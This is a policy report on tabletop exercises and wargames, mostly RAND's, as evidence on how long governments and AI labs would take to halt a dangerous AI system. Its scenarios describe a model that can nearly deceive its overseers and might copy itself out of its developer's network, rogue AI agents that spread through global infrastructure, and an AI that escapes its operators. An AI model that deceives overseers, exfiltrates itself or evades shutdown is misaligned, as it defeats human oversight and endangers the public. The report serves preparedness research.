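# Tabletop exercises and wargames as evidence on how long a decision to halt AI takes

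## What a halt decision involves and how exercises simulate one

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which people take assigned roles and respond to an invented crisis. Armed forces and emergency planners have long used them. In the 2020s, think tanks, forecasting groups and governments began running them about artificial intelligence (AI). The players learn that an AI system has become dangerous and have to decide whether to stop it. These exercises may therefore provide evidence on how long a laboratory or government would take to stop a model after learning that it was slipping out of control. A halt here means an effective stop to training, deploying or running an AI system. The trigger is the event or finding that ought to start the decision, and the time to halt runs from the trigger to the moment the stop takes effect.

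### From a warning to a stop

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case to examine how the US federal government would cope. A leading company has a new model that, by early estimates, makes its AI research ten times faster. Tests suggest the model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety team fears it may soon break out of the company's secure network and copy itself to a distant data centre. The team asks to slow or pause the research, but the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. Within a few days to a few months, the model far surpasses the best human scientists and the company no longer controls it.

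For a government to step in before that point, someone in it first has to notice the problem. Wasil and colleagues list ways the government might find out: regular interviews with laboratory staff, tests by government AI institutes, compulsory company reports, whistleblowers, and people who monitor public forums. In their story, some employees are worried enough to talk but don't know whom to contact.

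The next step is verification, which here means checking that the reported danger is real. Officials can't do much of this alone because, as the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House (2026) points out, private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. The case above has a worse difficulty, because the company's own evaluators believe they could not tell if the model were lying to them. So verification may have no natural end, and at some point a person with authority has to decide how much doubt to accept.

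Officials then have to choose exactly what to stop, and whether to talk to rivals and allies first. Chatham House recommends building diplomatic back-channels ahead of time, like the Cold War "red phones". Even the choice to consult can take several steps. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out eight criteria to go through in order before taking an incident to other countries. The halt order then needs political approval, in the United States probably from the President. Finally, engineers have to carry out the order and secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.

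Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government halt further development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. Nobody has timed a government against this target. The 48 hours begin at detection, so they exclude the time the safety team spent arguing with its own leadership. Talks with China come only afterwards, in a phase that Wasil and colleagues give "weeks to years", but a President who feared losing the lead might well want those talks before halting development.

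### Why the steps do not simply add up

Some of these steps can happen at the same time: lawyers can draft an order and diplomats can call other governments while engineers test the model. The time to halt is therefore the total duration of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which project planners call the critical path. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

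| Step | Invented duration | Cannot start until |
|---|---|---|
| Report the warning to government | 4 hours | the trigger occurs |
| Verify the danger | 40 hours | the report is in |
| Choose what to stop, draft the order | 10 hours | the report is in |
| Consult rivals and allies | 24 hours | the draft is ready |
| Get political approval | 12 hours | verification and consultation are both over |
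| Carry out the order | 6 hours | approval arrives |

The durations add up to 96 hours, but the halt takes only 62 because verification runs in parallel with drafting and consultation. The path through verification takes 4 + 40 + 12 + 6 = 62 hours, and the path through drafting and consultation takes 4 + 10 + 24 + 12 + 6 = 56 hours. Approval has to wait for both. If better tools cut verification from 40 hours to 20, the halt would come only 6 hours sooner, because the path through consultation would then be the longer one. If the diplomats finished their 24 hours of calls in one hour, the halt would still take 62 hours.

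A change in which steps must wait for others adds more delay. If the leaders refuse to call a rival until they know what they are dealing with, consultation has to wait for verification, and the total becomes 4 + 40 + 24 + 12 + 6 = 86 hours, although no single step takes longer.

Players in real exercises have reasoned this way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which the American research organisation RAND confronted players with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. If a runaway AI had caused it, the players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. If China had caused it, they wanted to move against China. They thought they could not do both, so much of the response depended on attribution (establishing who or what was responsible). They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating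 data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the table's terms, such measures fall outside the chain and can start at once.

### Three different things to stop

People use "halt" for at least three operations, and the exercises differ in which one they simulate.

Stopping training means suspending the computation that produces a new model. That computation runs in data centres that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop it alone, possibly before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

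Stopping deployment means withdrawing a finished model from use, usually by cutting off customers, though it can also mean cutting off the company's own staff. The difference matters in the case that Wasil and colleagues describe, where the model does its damage while working as a research assistant inside the company, so blocking every outside customer would not stop it.

Shutting down running systems means finding and disabling copies, perhaps on other people's machines, where the developer's own shutdown switch may not reach them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts loss-of-control incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Where it would be impossible, there is no halt time to estimate, and he argues for spending on resilience beforehand.

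In RAND's cyberattack scenario, the systems to be stopped are already running. In the second half, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, have spread through digital infrastructure around the world. In a separate set of sessions, the kind of stop required changed partway through. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played a national Cabinet whose country had a government-backed model, the fictional FlowGPT, which criminals were using for cyberattacks. The government had some control over that model, but in the second half the organisers added an open-weight rival, a model whose weights anyone can download, with the same abilities and few safeguards. An order to the developer could not recall downloaded copies of the rival, so a figure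 for how fast a Cabinet can withdraw FlowGPT would be of little use in estimating how long it takes to stop an open-weight model.

The policy literature adds a fourth, much broader meaning. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Halt" to mean a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, which they think might have to last decades. They call the technical, legal and institutional machinery for starting a Halt on demand an "Off Switch". Building that machinery would take far longer than using it, so estimates depend heavily on whether they assume it already exists.

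American lawmakers are now arguing over which of these a "kill switch" should do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told California's governor in October 2026 that it opposes requirements for switches that shut down an entire model. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the company would rather disable the misbehaving agent or cut off the customer concerned, which it says would work better. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this narrower version, though it could also be quicker to approve, since it disrupts fewer people. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes a broader plan from the governor's side, with protocols for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, along with an admission that models already running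 on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it remains unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Players in an exercise face the same three uncertainties, usually with about an hour to deal with them.

### The formats

Zwarts and Palicka, in *Can wargaming help*, describe wargaming as "an exercise or simulation of a threatening situation", which covers nearly everything in this field. A stricter definition requires opposing sides whose decisions change what happens next, and many so-called AI wargames have only one side.

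The shortest format is the decision game, which lasts one or two hours. A single group sits at one table, hears a briefing and makes one or two choices. RAND's "Day After" sessions follow this format, although RAND calls them tabletop exercises. They take two hours, have ten to sixteen players and require no preparation, so the organisers can repeat them with many groups. Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours.

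A fuller tabletop exercise takes between half a day and a day, which gives players time to split into groups, disagree and reconvene. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, grew out of a full-day session in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and Cabinet. People from government, universities and business took part, and the breakout groups had facilitators.

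Armed forces also run wargames that last several days. Teams sit in separate rooms and submit their moves to umpires, who work out the results and send back a new situation. This format can show delay between rivals, because one side has to wait for the other's answer. It takes a great deal of senior people's time, and few, if any, AI exercises of that length have been published.

Players normally represent an office, such as the Treasury, and its interests, without imitating the person who runs it. A facilitator runs the exercise. In the RAND sessions, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired a meeting of Cabinet-level officials, while a subject expert briefed the players and notetakers wrote down what they argued about. Players take turns, and each turn represents a period of time in the scenario.

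Exercises determine the consequences of players' actions in several ways. The designers can write the next turn in advance, so it happens whatever the players choose. RAND's two-turn sessions do this, so the AI agents spread in the second turn even if the players recommended shutting things down everywhere in the first. Alternatively, the facilitator can decide on the spot what an order achieves, or the designers can supply rules, often with dice, that give an action a certain chance of success. In a two-sided game, the opponents' actions determine much of what happens.

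How an exercise determines what follows a decision is critical to what it can show about time. If the second turn is written in advance, deciding quickly can't improve the players' situation in that turn. If a facilitator rules that a shutdown takes three days, that duration is the facilitator's guess, and a duration rolled from a dice table likewise depends on the guesses of whoever wrote the table.

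### Three clocks

Two hours in a conference room can represent a week of crisis, so this section distinguishes three kinds of time. Playing time is the minutes the players spend on the exercise. Scenario time is the days or months that pass in the story. Real elapsed time is how long a real government or company would take, or did take, to get from the trigger to the halt.

RAND's cyberattack sessions had two hours of playing time. The designers set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and put about a week of scenario time between the first and second turns. None of these figures measures how long officials would need. If a group spends fifty minutes on attribution and ten on everything else, that suggests a real meeting might get stuck on attribution, but there is no fixed rate for converting those fifty minutes into days. Only real elapsed time can show how long a halt would take.

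### Why anyone uses games for this

Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when analysts do not yet know which factors in a policy problem matter or how those factors affect one another. Their four sessions dealt with a technology that was still hypothetical. They wanted to learn which judgments officials would try to make, and which capabilities and plans officials would wish they had.

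There was also very little else to study, because no government had ordered a halt to frontier AI development when most of these exercises took place. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no public government order to stop a training run, although companies have paused some of their own runs.

A government order has already led a company to halt deployment of AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, and announced the same day that it was doing so. Its other models stayed available. Fortune (2026) reported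 that by 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

There is now one real case of a government-ordered stop. The visible part was fast, but it was only the last step. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a reported method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered minor, and its statement does not give the date when officials first heard of the method. The account therefore leaves out the days or weeks in which officials checked the report, argued about it and obtained approval, which are the steps the exercises mostly cover.

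Proposed laws would set some of these intervals. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a House committee in late November, companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that took the full 15 days to report would take more than seven times as long as Wasil and colleagues allow for the entire emergency halt. The bill also covers only systems that a developer offers to others, so a model used solely inside the company, like the one in Wasil and colleagues' case, would seem to fall outside it. The California plan would cut that state's reporting limit from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent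 catastrophe, and would keep a shutdown order in force while the company appeals. Another bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That bill is also in committee.

The United States currently has no routine for the middle of the chain. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Several leading companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they accepted in December for outside auditors, board committees and internal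 monitoring. The list does not include a procedure for stopping a model.

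## RAND's exercises with United States officials

If an AI crisis reached the White House, the Principals Committee would probably be one of the first groups to discuss a halt. This Cabinet-level part of the National Security Council advises the President in emergencies. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players act as members of the committee and advise on what the President should do. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of sessions has grown from 52 in October 2025 to hundreds, but that figure includes sessions for industry leaders, academics and foreign partners as well as American officials.

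### How a session runs

The format adapts a method that RAND researchers developed for other security problems. A session opens with intelligence reports and public news about a crisis, and the players can question the expert who briefs them. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, the options their staffs have prepared and the likely consequences of each option, and the group recommends a course to the President. In turn two, the expert explains how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the process. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it.

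Smith and colleagues expect Washington's policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to develop mainly through crises that demand a response, rather than through laws passed in advance. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, although researchers dispute the definition. Since nobody knows which crisis will come, RAND wanted many people with different backgrounds to try out several. It kept the sessions to two hours with no preparation because senior people are easier to recruit for a short session than for a two-day one.

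Notetakers record the key issues that players tried to settle and the capabilities and playbooks they wanted, whether players asked for these outright or the discussion implied them. RAND analysts who watched the session then use the notes to identify the judgments on which the recommendations depended. The method that Smith and colleagues describe does not include timing the discussion, and they publish no durations. Girven counts "moments of hesitation" among the data that each run adds, so the notes may contain something about pace.

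In a two-hour exercise with twelve players and an hour for each turn, each player could speak for at most about five minutes per turn on average, and briefings reduced that time.

The format also leaves out several steps that would take a real government time. Staff draft the options before the session. No one plays the President, so the session ends with a recommendation that nobody has to approve, and no engineer has to carry it out. The exercise covers only the debate among Cabinet members over what is happening and what to do about it, which would be just part of the time a real halt takes.

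### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is RAND's scenario about a cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND ran its four sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players learn that the attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The committee has to consider taking military action against the suspected states and shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

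In turn two, the players hear that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories. The players have to guess the agents' goals because the agents don't communicate.

The four groups had very different members:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
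| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, along with former officials as senior as deputy secretary. Only 17 of the 50 players counted as current or former officials, and 11 of those played in run 4. By Smith and colleagues' figures, run 3 had one official among its twelve players and no former principals, although they write as though every group included some.

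Run 4 is therefore the best evidence on how people with government experience would argue, while run 3 mostly shows how junior analysts imagine that argument. Unfortunately, Smith and colleagues do not report the runs separately. They note that a point came up in one, two or all four runs but rarely make clear which, so a reader can't tell whether the officials got stuck in the same places as the analysts. Where all four groups did the same thing, their different make-up is a modest reason to take the finding more seriously.

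The four runs were also not exact repeats. Between sessions, RAND made "small changes" to the scenario and to the options that staff offered, to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues do not list those changes. A group that is given the option to isolate data centres will probably spend time discussing data centres, so some of the agreement between groups may come from the options they were given.

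### The argument about who did it

Every group discussed who was behind the attack, because the responses they favoured for different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched it, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. That would have ruled out the joint network lockdown they wanted if a rogue AI was responsible. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

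Participants asked who had built or owned the AI agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Knowing that AI agents had carried it out would not have answered these questions. An agent that escaped by accident from a Chinese laboratory might call for cooperation with Beijing, whereas a deliberate release would look like an act of war.

All four groups worried about further attacks, and players said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. A real committee would have reason both to wait until it knew the culprit and to act before the next attack. The reports give no way to predict which it would do, and the choice may well depend on how many people had died by then.

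### What the players could shut down

Attribution delayed the military and diplomatic response more than it delayed the shutdown. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down potentially infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but they did not know how the government could do it. Every group questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such systems. Players therefore asked for narrower options, such as turning off only the riskiest systems, but then found that they didn't know which systems those were.

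Players had the same trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to take the most vulnerable parts offline before the attackers reached them, but had nothing better to work from than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers whole areas of the economy, so an engineer can't use it to decide which plant to disconnect first.

Even with a good list, the government would need the private companies that build, sell and operate the robots to act on it. Players pointed out that many of the robots may have come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to be involved too. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, because a compromised system might not respond to a command sent over the network. Two groups that backcast also raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in so many products, and wondered whether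 the government could work with that many companies.

Before ordering a shutdown, players also asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the public. They expected large social and economic effects. Producing these estimates is separate from verifying the danger, so a government could be certain that the agents were spreading and still spend days finding out which hospitals would lose power if it acted.

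Players had to deal with infected systems, not decide whether to halt the training of frontier models. In every run, at least some argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they asked for a playbook that would keep research and development going during one. These players could support switching off delivery robots and still refuse to pause a laboratory's AI development. The sessions are therefore weak evidence of how the same committee would respond to a request to stop a training run, even apart from the question of how long it would take to decide.

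In turn two, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, though players were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players also thought it would be useful to capture and study versions of the AI model. That could slow a shutdown, since cutting the power to a data centre may destroy the copy that analysts want, but Smith and colleagues do not report any group arguing over this.

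### Contact with Beijing

Once the players knew that AI agents were loose around the world, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They also expected difficulty setting up the necessary communication in the time the scenario allowed. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI to be in place beforehand, so that officials on both sides would know the subject and could coordinate a response.

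Players in one run also noted that agents this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust ordinary calls or messages. The group's plans depended on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society, and it would have needed secure communications with all of them. Carrying out a shutdown order may take longer than issuing it if the recipients cannot authenticate it.

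Players worried that China and other states might exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter them. The United States would need careful diplomacy to ask Beijing for help with Chinese networks while warning it to keep away from Taiwan, and the talks could slow down while each side judged whether the other was sincere.

The exercise couldn't show how long it would take to secure China's cooperation because nobody played China. In a real crisis, Chinese officials would have to determine the source of the attack themselves, and might well suspect Washington. They would then have to verify American claims about the agents and get approval from their own leaders. A game with a team playing China could at least show whether that team would agree to cooperate, and on what conditions.

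### Actions that don't depend on the culprit

Players looked for measures that they could justify whoever was responsible, and Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They named three:

- hardening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

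Only one of these measures, isolating data centres, stops an AI system from operating. Hardening defences makes a system more difficult to attack, and a plan to neutralise robots leaves them running until someone carries it out.

Officials can isolate a data centre without knowing who launched the attack, but they still need to know which data centres are compromised. In some cases this may be easier to find out than who was responsible, since a company can inspect its own servers without knowing anything about Beijing's intentions. In the scenario, however, players thought the government had limited access to information about the AI's behaviour and would have to get it from the owners and operators of the affected networks. To isolate a data centre within hours, an official would first need its operator to respond quickly and report the damage honestly.

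The label "no-regret" means only that a measure makes sense whoever is to blame, and the measure can still do a lot of harm. If a government isolates a data centre that turns out to be clean, the data centre's customers lose whatever they were running there. Players worried about the side effects of their emergency measures, so they might have regretted some of the "no-regret" actions too.

A government could shorten the time to halt AI by approving the measures on such a list before a crisis. The sessions didn't test this, because no group had a prepared list and players came up with the measures during the exercise.

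### A week that the designers wrote

RAND's designers decided that a week would pass in the game before the expert's second briefing, when the players learned who had attacked. If they had written "one day" or "two months" instead, the players' argument in turn one and the report's findings about attribution would probably have been much the same. The four runs support the claim that officials want to know who attacked them before they choose an international response. They don't provide an estimate of how long it takes to find out, and four groups would be too few to establish a typical figure even if someone had timed them.

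Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, or could use a scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND could compare groups given these advantages with groups that lack them. If it also recorded when each group settled on a recommendation, the difference in timing would show how much of the arguing came from uncertainty about the attacker. RAND's public summaries of its later games do not mention such a comparison.

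RAND has come closest to a finding about the pace of decisions in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), which covers seven games it ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Players included former federal officials, law students and academics. In the scenario, China stirs up American anger over AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to reach decisions on attribution and response "within useful time frames" because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

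The designers control how fast the campaign escalates, and therefore what counts as useful, so that phrase is not a measurement. A slower story would have given the same players time to spare. The games do suggest that attribution gets harder when an attack mixes several methods and some of the people involved are ordinary protesters. RAND also found gaps in coordination between federal and state authorities. State and local officials may face such a campaign first and have to respond without clear communication from Washington. In a real halt, a state governor would be another party to consult, but Robot Insurgency included only members of a federal committee.

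### When players wouldn't wait

Players in a different scenario were willing to act without knowing who was behind an attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions that RAND ran in 2025 under the name Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair weaknesses in software. The United States has long had secret access to Chinese networks, but starts to lose it as the system patches the holes. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the culprit could also be an AI that has escaped its operators or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

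Many players wanted to respond aggressively. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks while it lasted, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They lacked reliable intelligence on what the system could do and didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed.

In both scenarios the players faced an unknown attacker that might be China, and they complained about not knowing who it was. The Cyber Surprise players had an asset that was losing value by the hour, which seems to have made them less willing to wait for proof. This suggests that the time officials spend on verification depends partly on what they expect to lose by waiting. The same could be true of a decision to halt AI, where a committee might act on thin evidence if it believed a model would copy itself that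 night, but take a full month if it thought it had one.

The players were also considering an unusual kind of halt, the sabotage of a rival's running system. Sabotage doesn't require the owner's consent, but it could provoke retaliation, and if the real attacker was a third party, it would start a second crisis without ending the first. The players' speed isn't evidence that Washington could quickly halt an American model, because that decision would set officials against a domestic company and its customers.

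*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar link between perceived time and willingness to act. RAND ran the scenario six times. It begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn two, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

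The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Predd and colleagues also found that players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder Chinese AI, while those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

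Bypassing procedure would shorten approval, so in principle it would help a government halt AI quickly. However, the players who favoured it were the ones who saw AGI as a race. Predd and colleagues do not report that the players most worried about safety wanted to bypass anything, and the course those players preferred, an understanding with China, would require the slowest kind of consultation. People who want to halt a system may therefore take longer to get their way than people who want to accelerate it, although with only six sessions, this split could easily be due to which players happened to take part.

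### Checking a company's claim

Two Moonshots posed a different verification problem from Robot Insurgency because no attack had occurred. The players had to judge whether a company's claim about its own model was true, when the company stood to gain government support if they believed it. They had to judge China's 12-month target in a similar way, since it also rested on assumptions about what AI could soon do.

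They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. That is harder than testing the model, because officials could confirm that a system had passed a given threshold and still disagree about what the threshold meant for national security. A group deciding whether to halt AI could similarly accept a laboratory's test results and then spend its time arguing about whether the system was dangerous enough to stop.

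A company asking for support has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do, but a company that fears a shutdown has a reason to understate it. In both cases, officials who rely on the company's own figures have to allow for its incentives, which takes time unless they can run tests themselves.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario is called Business and Civil Society, and the other is an economic crisis. The players included former officials, business leaders and civil-society leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia. They also repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling the technology could resist oversight, so governments would have to negotiate for information. RAND recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI themselves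 and stop relying on laboratories' reports about their own systems.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND report, recommends that the government expand its pool of AI experts and its access to expertise, and continue to wargame scenarios. Robot Insurgency players disagreed less about the need for such expertise than about where to find it. Many noted that the experts work at private companies, and some suggested partnering quickly with the laboratories. That would probably give officials answers sooner than building a public team from nothing, but if a laboratory's own model caused the crisis, the government's partner would also be under investigation.

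### Moving steps out of the crisis

Players across the scenarios repeatedly asked for things that would have to be in place in advance. Several of these would shorten the time to halt, either by letting a step happen before the trigger or by making the trigger come earlier.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their top need.

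Early warning gives officials more time before the harm grows, which can be worth as much as a faster decision, though it doesn't speed up the decision itself. The players also disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them, and over whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or changed the problem entirely. Those disagreements would recur in a real decision to withdraw a model. By the time of the outbreak, withdrawing the model would not affect the virus already in circulation, so the case for a stop would rest on preventing another outbreak. Officials busy with a pandemic might reasonably leave that until later.

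After the economic games, RAND recommended a more direct way to shorten approval, which is for lawmakers to authorise emergency financial measures in advance that take effect once job losses cross a set threshold. Nobody in those summaries applies the idea to stopping an AI system, but a similar law could order a company to suspend a model's deployment as soon as a specified test result came in, and officials could argue about lifting the suspension afterwards. It would be difficult to choose a test that everyone accepts, because a dangerous capability might show up only in tests that the developer runs, whereas unemployment figures come from a statistical agency. The players in the economic games also found no easy answer to competition with China, and a threshold that halts only American models would reopen that argument whenever a model came close to crossing it.

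RAND published two more collections in 2026 that draw on some of these scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, including Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and Remote Control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held or set in Europe, which are separate from the Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Pooling the collections to get a larger sample may count some sessions twice, because Business and Civil Society appears in both 26-game collections and their dates overlap.

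There is also reason to be careful with the newest findings on delay. For the economic games, notetakers filled in a standard template, a RAND-internal AI tool synthesised the notes, and people reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to find themes that recur across dozens of sessions. But each stage could easily drop details that matter for learning how long a halt takes, such as a long silence or twenty minutes lost to a misunderstanding about who has the authority to act.

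## Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The players in Robot Insurgency struggled to work out who had attacked them. RAND's European exercises mostly removed that problem, because the players knew which AI model the criminals were using and which company had built it. The European players still spent time arguing before they responded.

RAND developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Between 45 and 60 senior officials took part across the three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Most players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, so the European sessions are better evidence of how people in government would argue, at least in Europe.

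The sessions followed the "Day After" format, but the players acted as a national Cabinet. A Cabinet can usually make the decision itself, whereas the Principals Committee can only advise a President, so these discussions were closer to an actual order. Real Cabinets in Germany and the Netherlands are normally coalitions, and ministers from rival parties might need longer to agree than a group of civil servants.

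The organisers wanted to help officials engage with the risks described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An exercise with that purpose works best if players run into problems they haven't planned for, so the designers probably hoped to provoke some of the hesitation.

### A model the state had paid for

The state has funded and publicly backed the developer of FlowGPT, the model that criminals are using for cyberattacks. In principle, the Cabinet could press the company to close the criminals' accounts, tighten the model's safeguards, limit who may use it, or fully halt deployment by taking it offline. RAND's summary of the sessions lists restricting access to the model among the players' ideas for protecting infrastructure, but does not mention any group withdrawing it altogether.

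Before choosing among such measures, the players had to decide how serious the situation was. They had no agreed point at which AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. RAND found that they spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding, but it does not report how long.

The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency left little doubt that there was a crisis. Cybercrime leaves more room for doubt, because criminals attack companies and hospitals every day, with or without AI. When the number of attacks climbs steadily, no single day stands out as the trigger, and two ministers can look at the same graph and disagree in good faith about whether there is a crisis.

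Suppose the attacks are growing exponentially and double every ten days (an invented rate). A Cabinet that waits for twice as many attacks as its neighbour will start ten days later, and one that waits for four times as many will start twenty days later. Whatever the starting number, the extra wait is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds. A disagreement over the threshold could therefore cause a longer delay than a slow meeting. It also makes the time to halt hard to define, since the delay is much longer when measured from the first AI-assisted attack than from the point when ministers accept that they have a crisis.

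National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't work out what to protect first. Even with a written definition of "crisis", a Cabinet that learned that attacks had doubled would not know whether its hospitals could withstand them.

### Taking the developer's word

The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT independently. They had to rely on what the developer chose to share, including risk assessments that might be biased. Players in Two Moonshots also had to judge a company's claims about its own model, but neither exercise shows how long it would take to get an independent assessment.

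In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute published its test results within six days of the announcement. The testing may have taken longer, because the institute may have had access to the model beforehand.

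The European Union waited much longer for access to Mythos. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reports that several meetings between Anthropic and EU officials led to no direct talks on access, while OpenAI offered the EU a comparable model. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos, and that the American government had sharply restricted the model's distribution abroad.

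A Cabinet that funds the developer should be able to get access sooner. RAND suggests that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. They would need to write that condition into the contract before a crisis, because threatening to withdraw funding during one could start another negotiation. The European Commission gained broad powers to investigate AI companies in the summer of 2026 and has since sent them more than 30 requests for information. Those powers might help a national Cabinet, but it would also have another institution to consult.

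### Turning on a national champion

A "national champion" is a company that a government supports so that the country has a strong competitor in some industry. In the exercise, ministers who acted against FlowGPT's developer would be admitting that they had governed it badly and damaging a company they had treated as a strategic asset.

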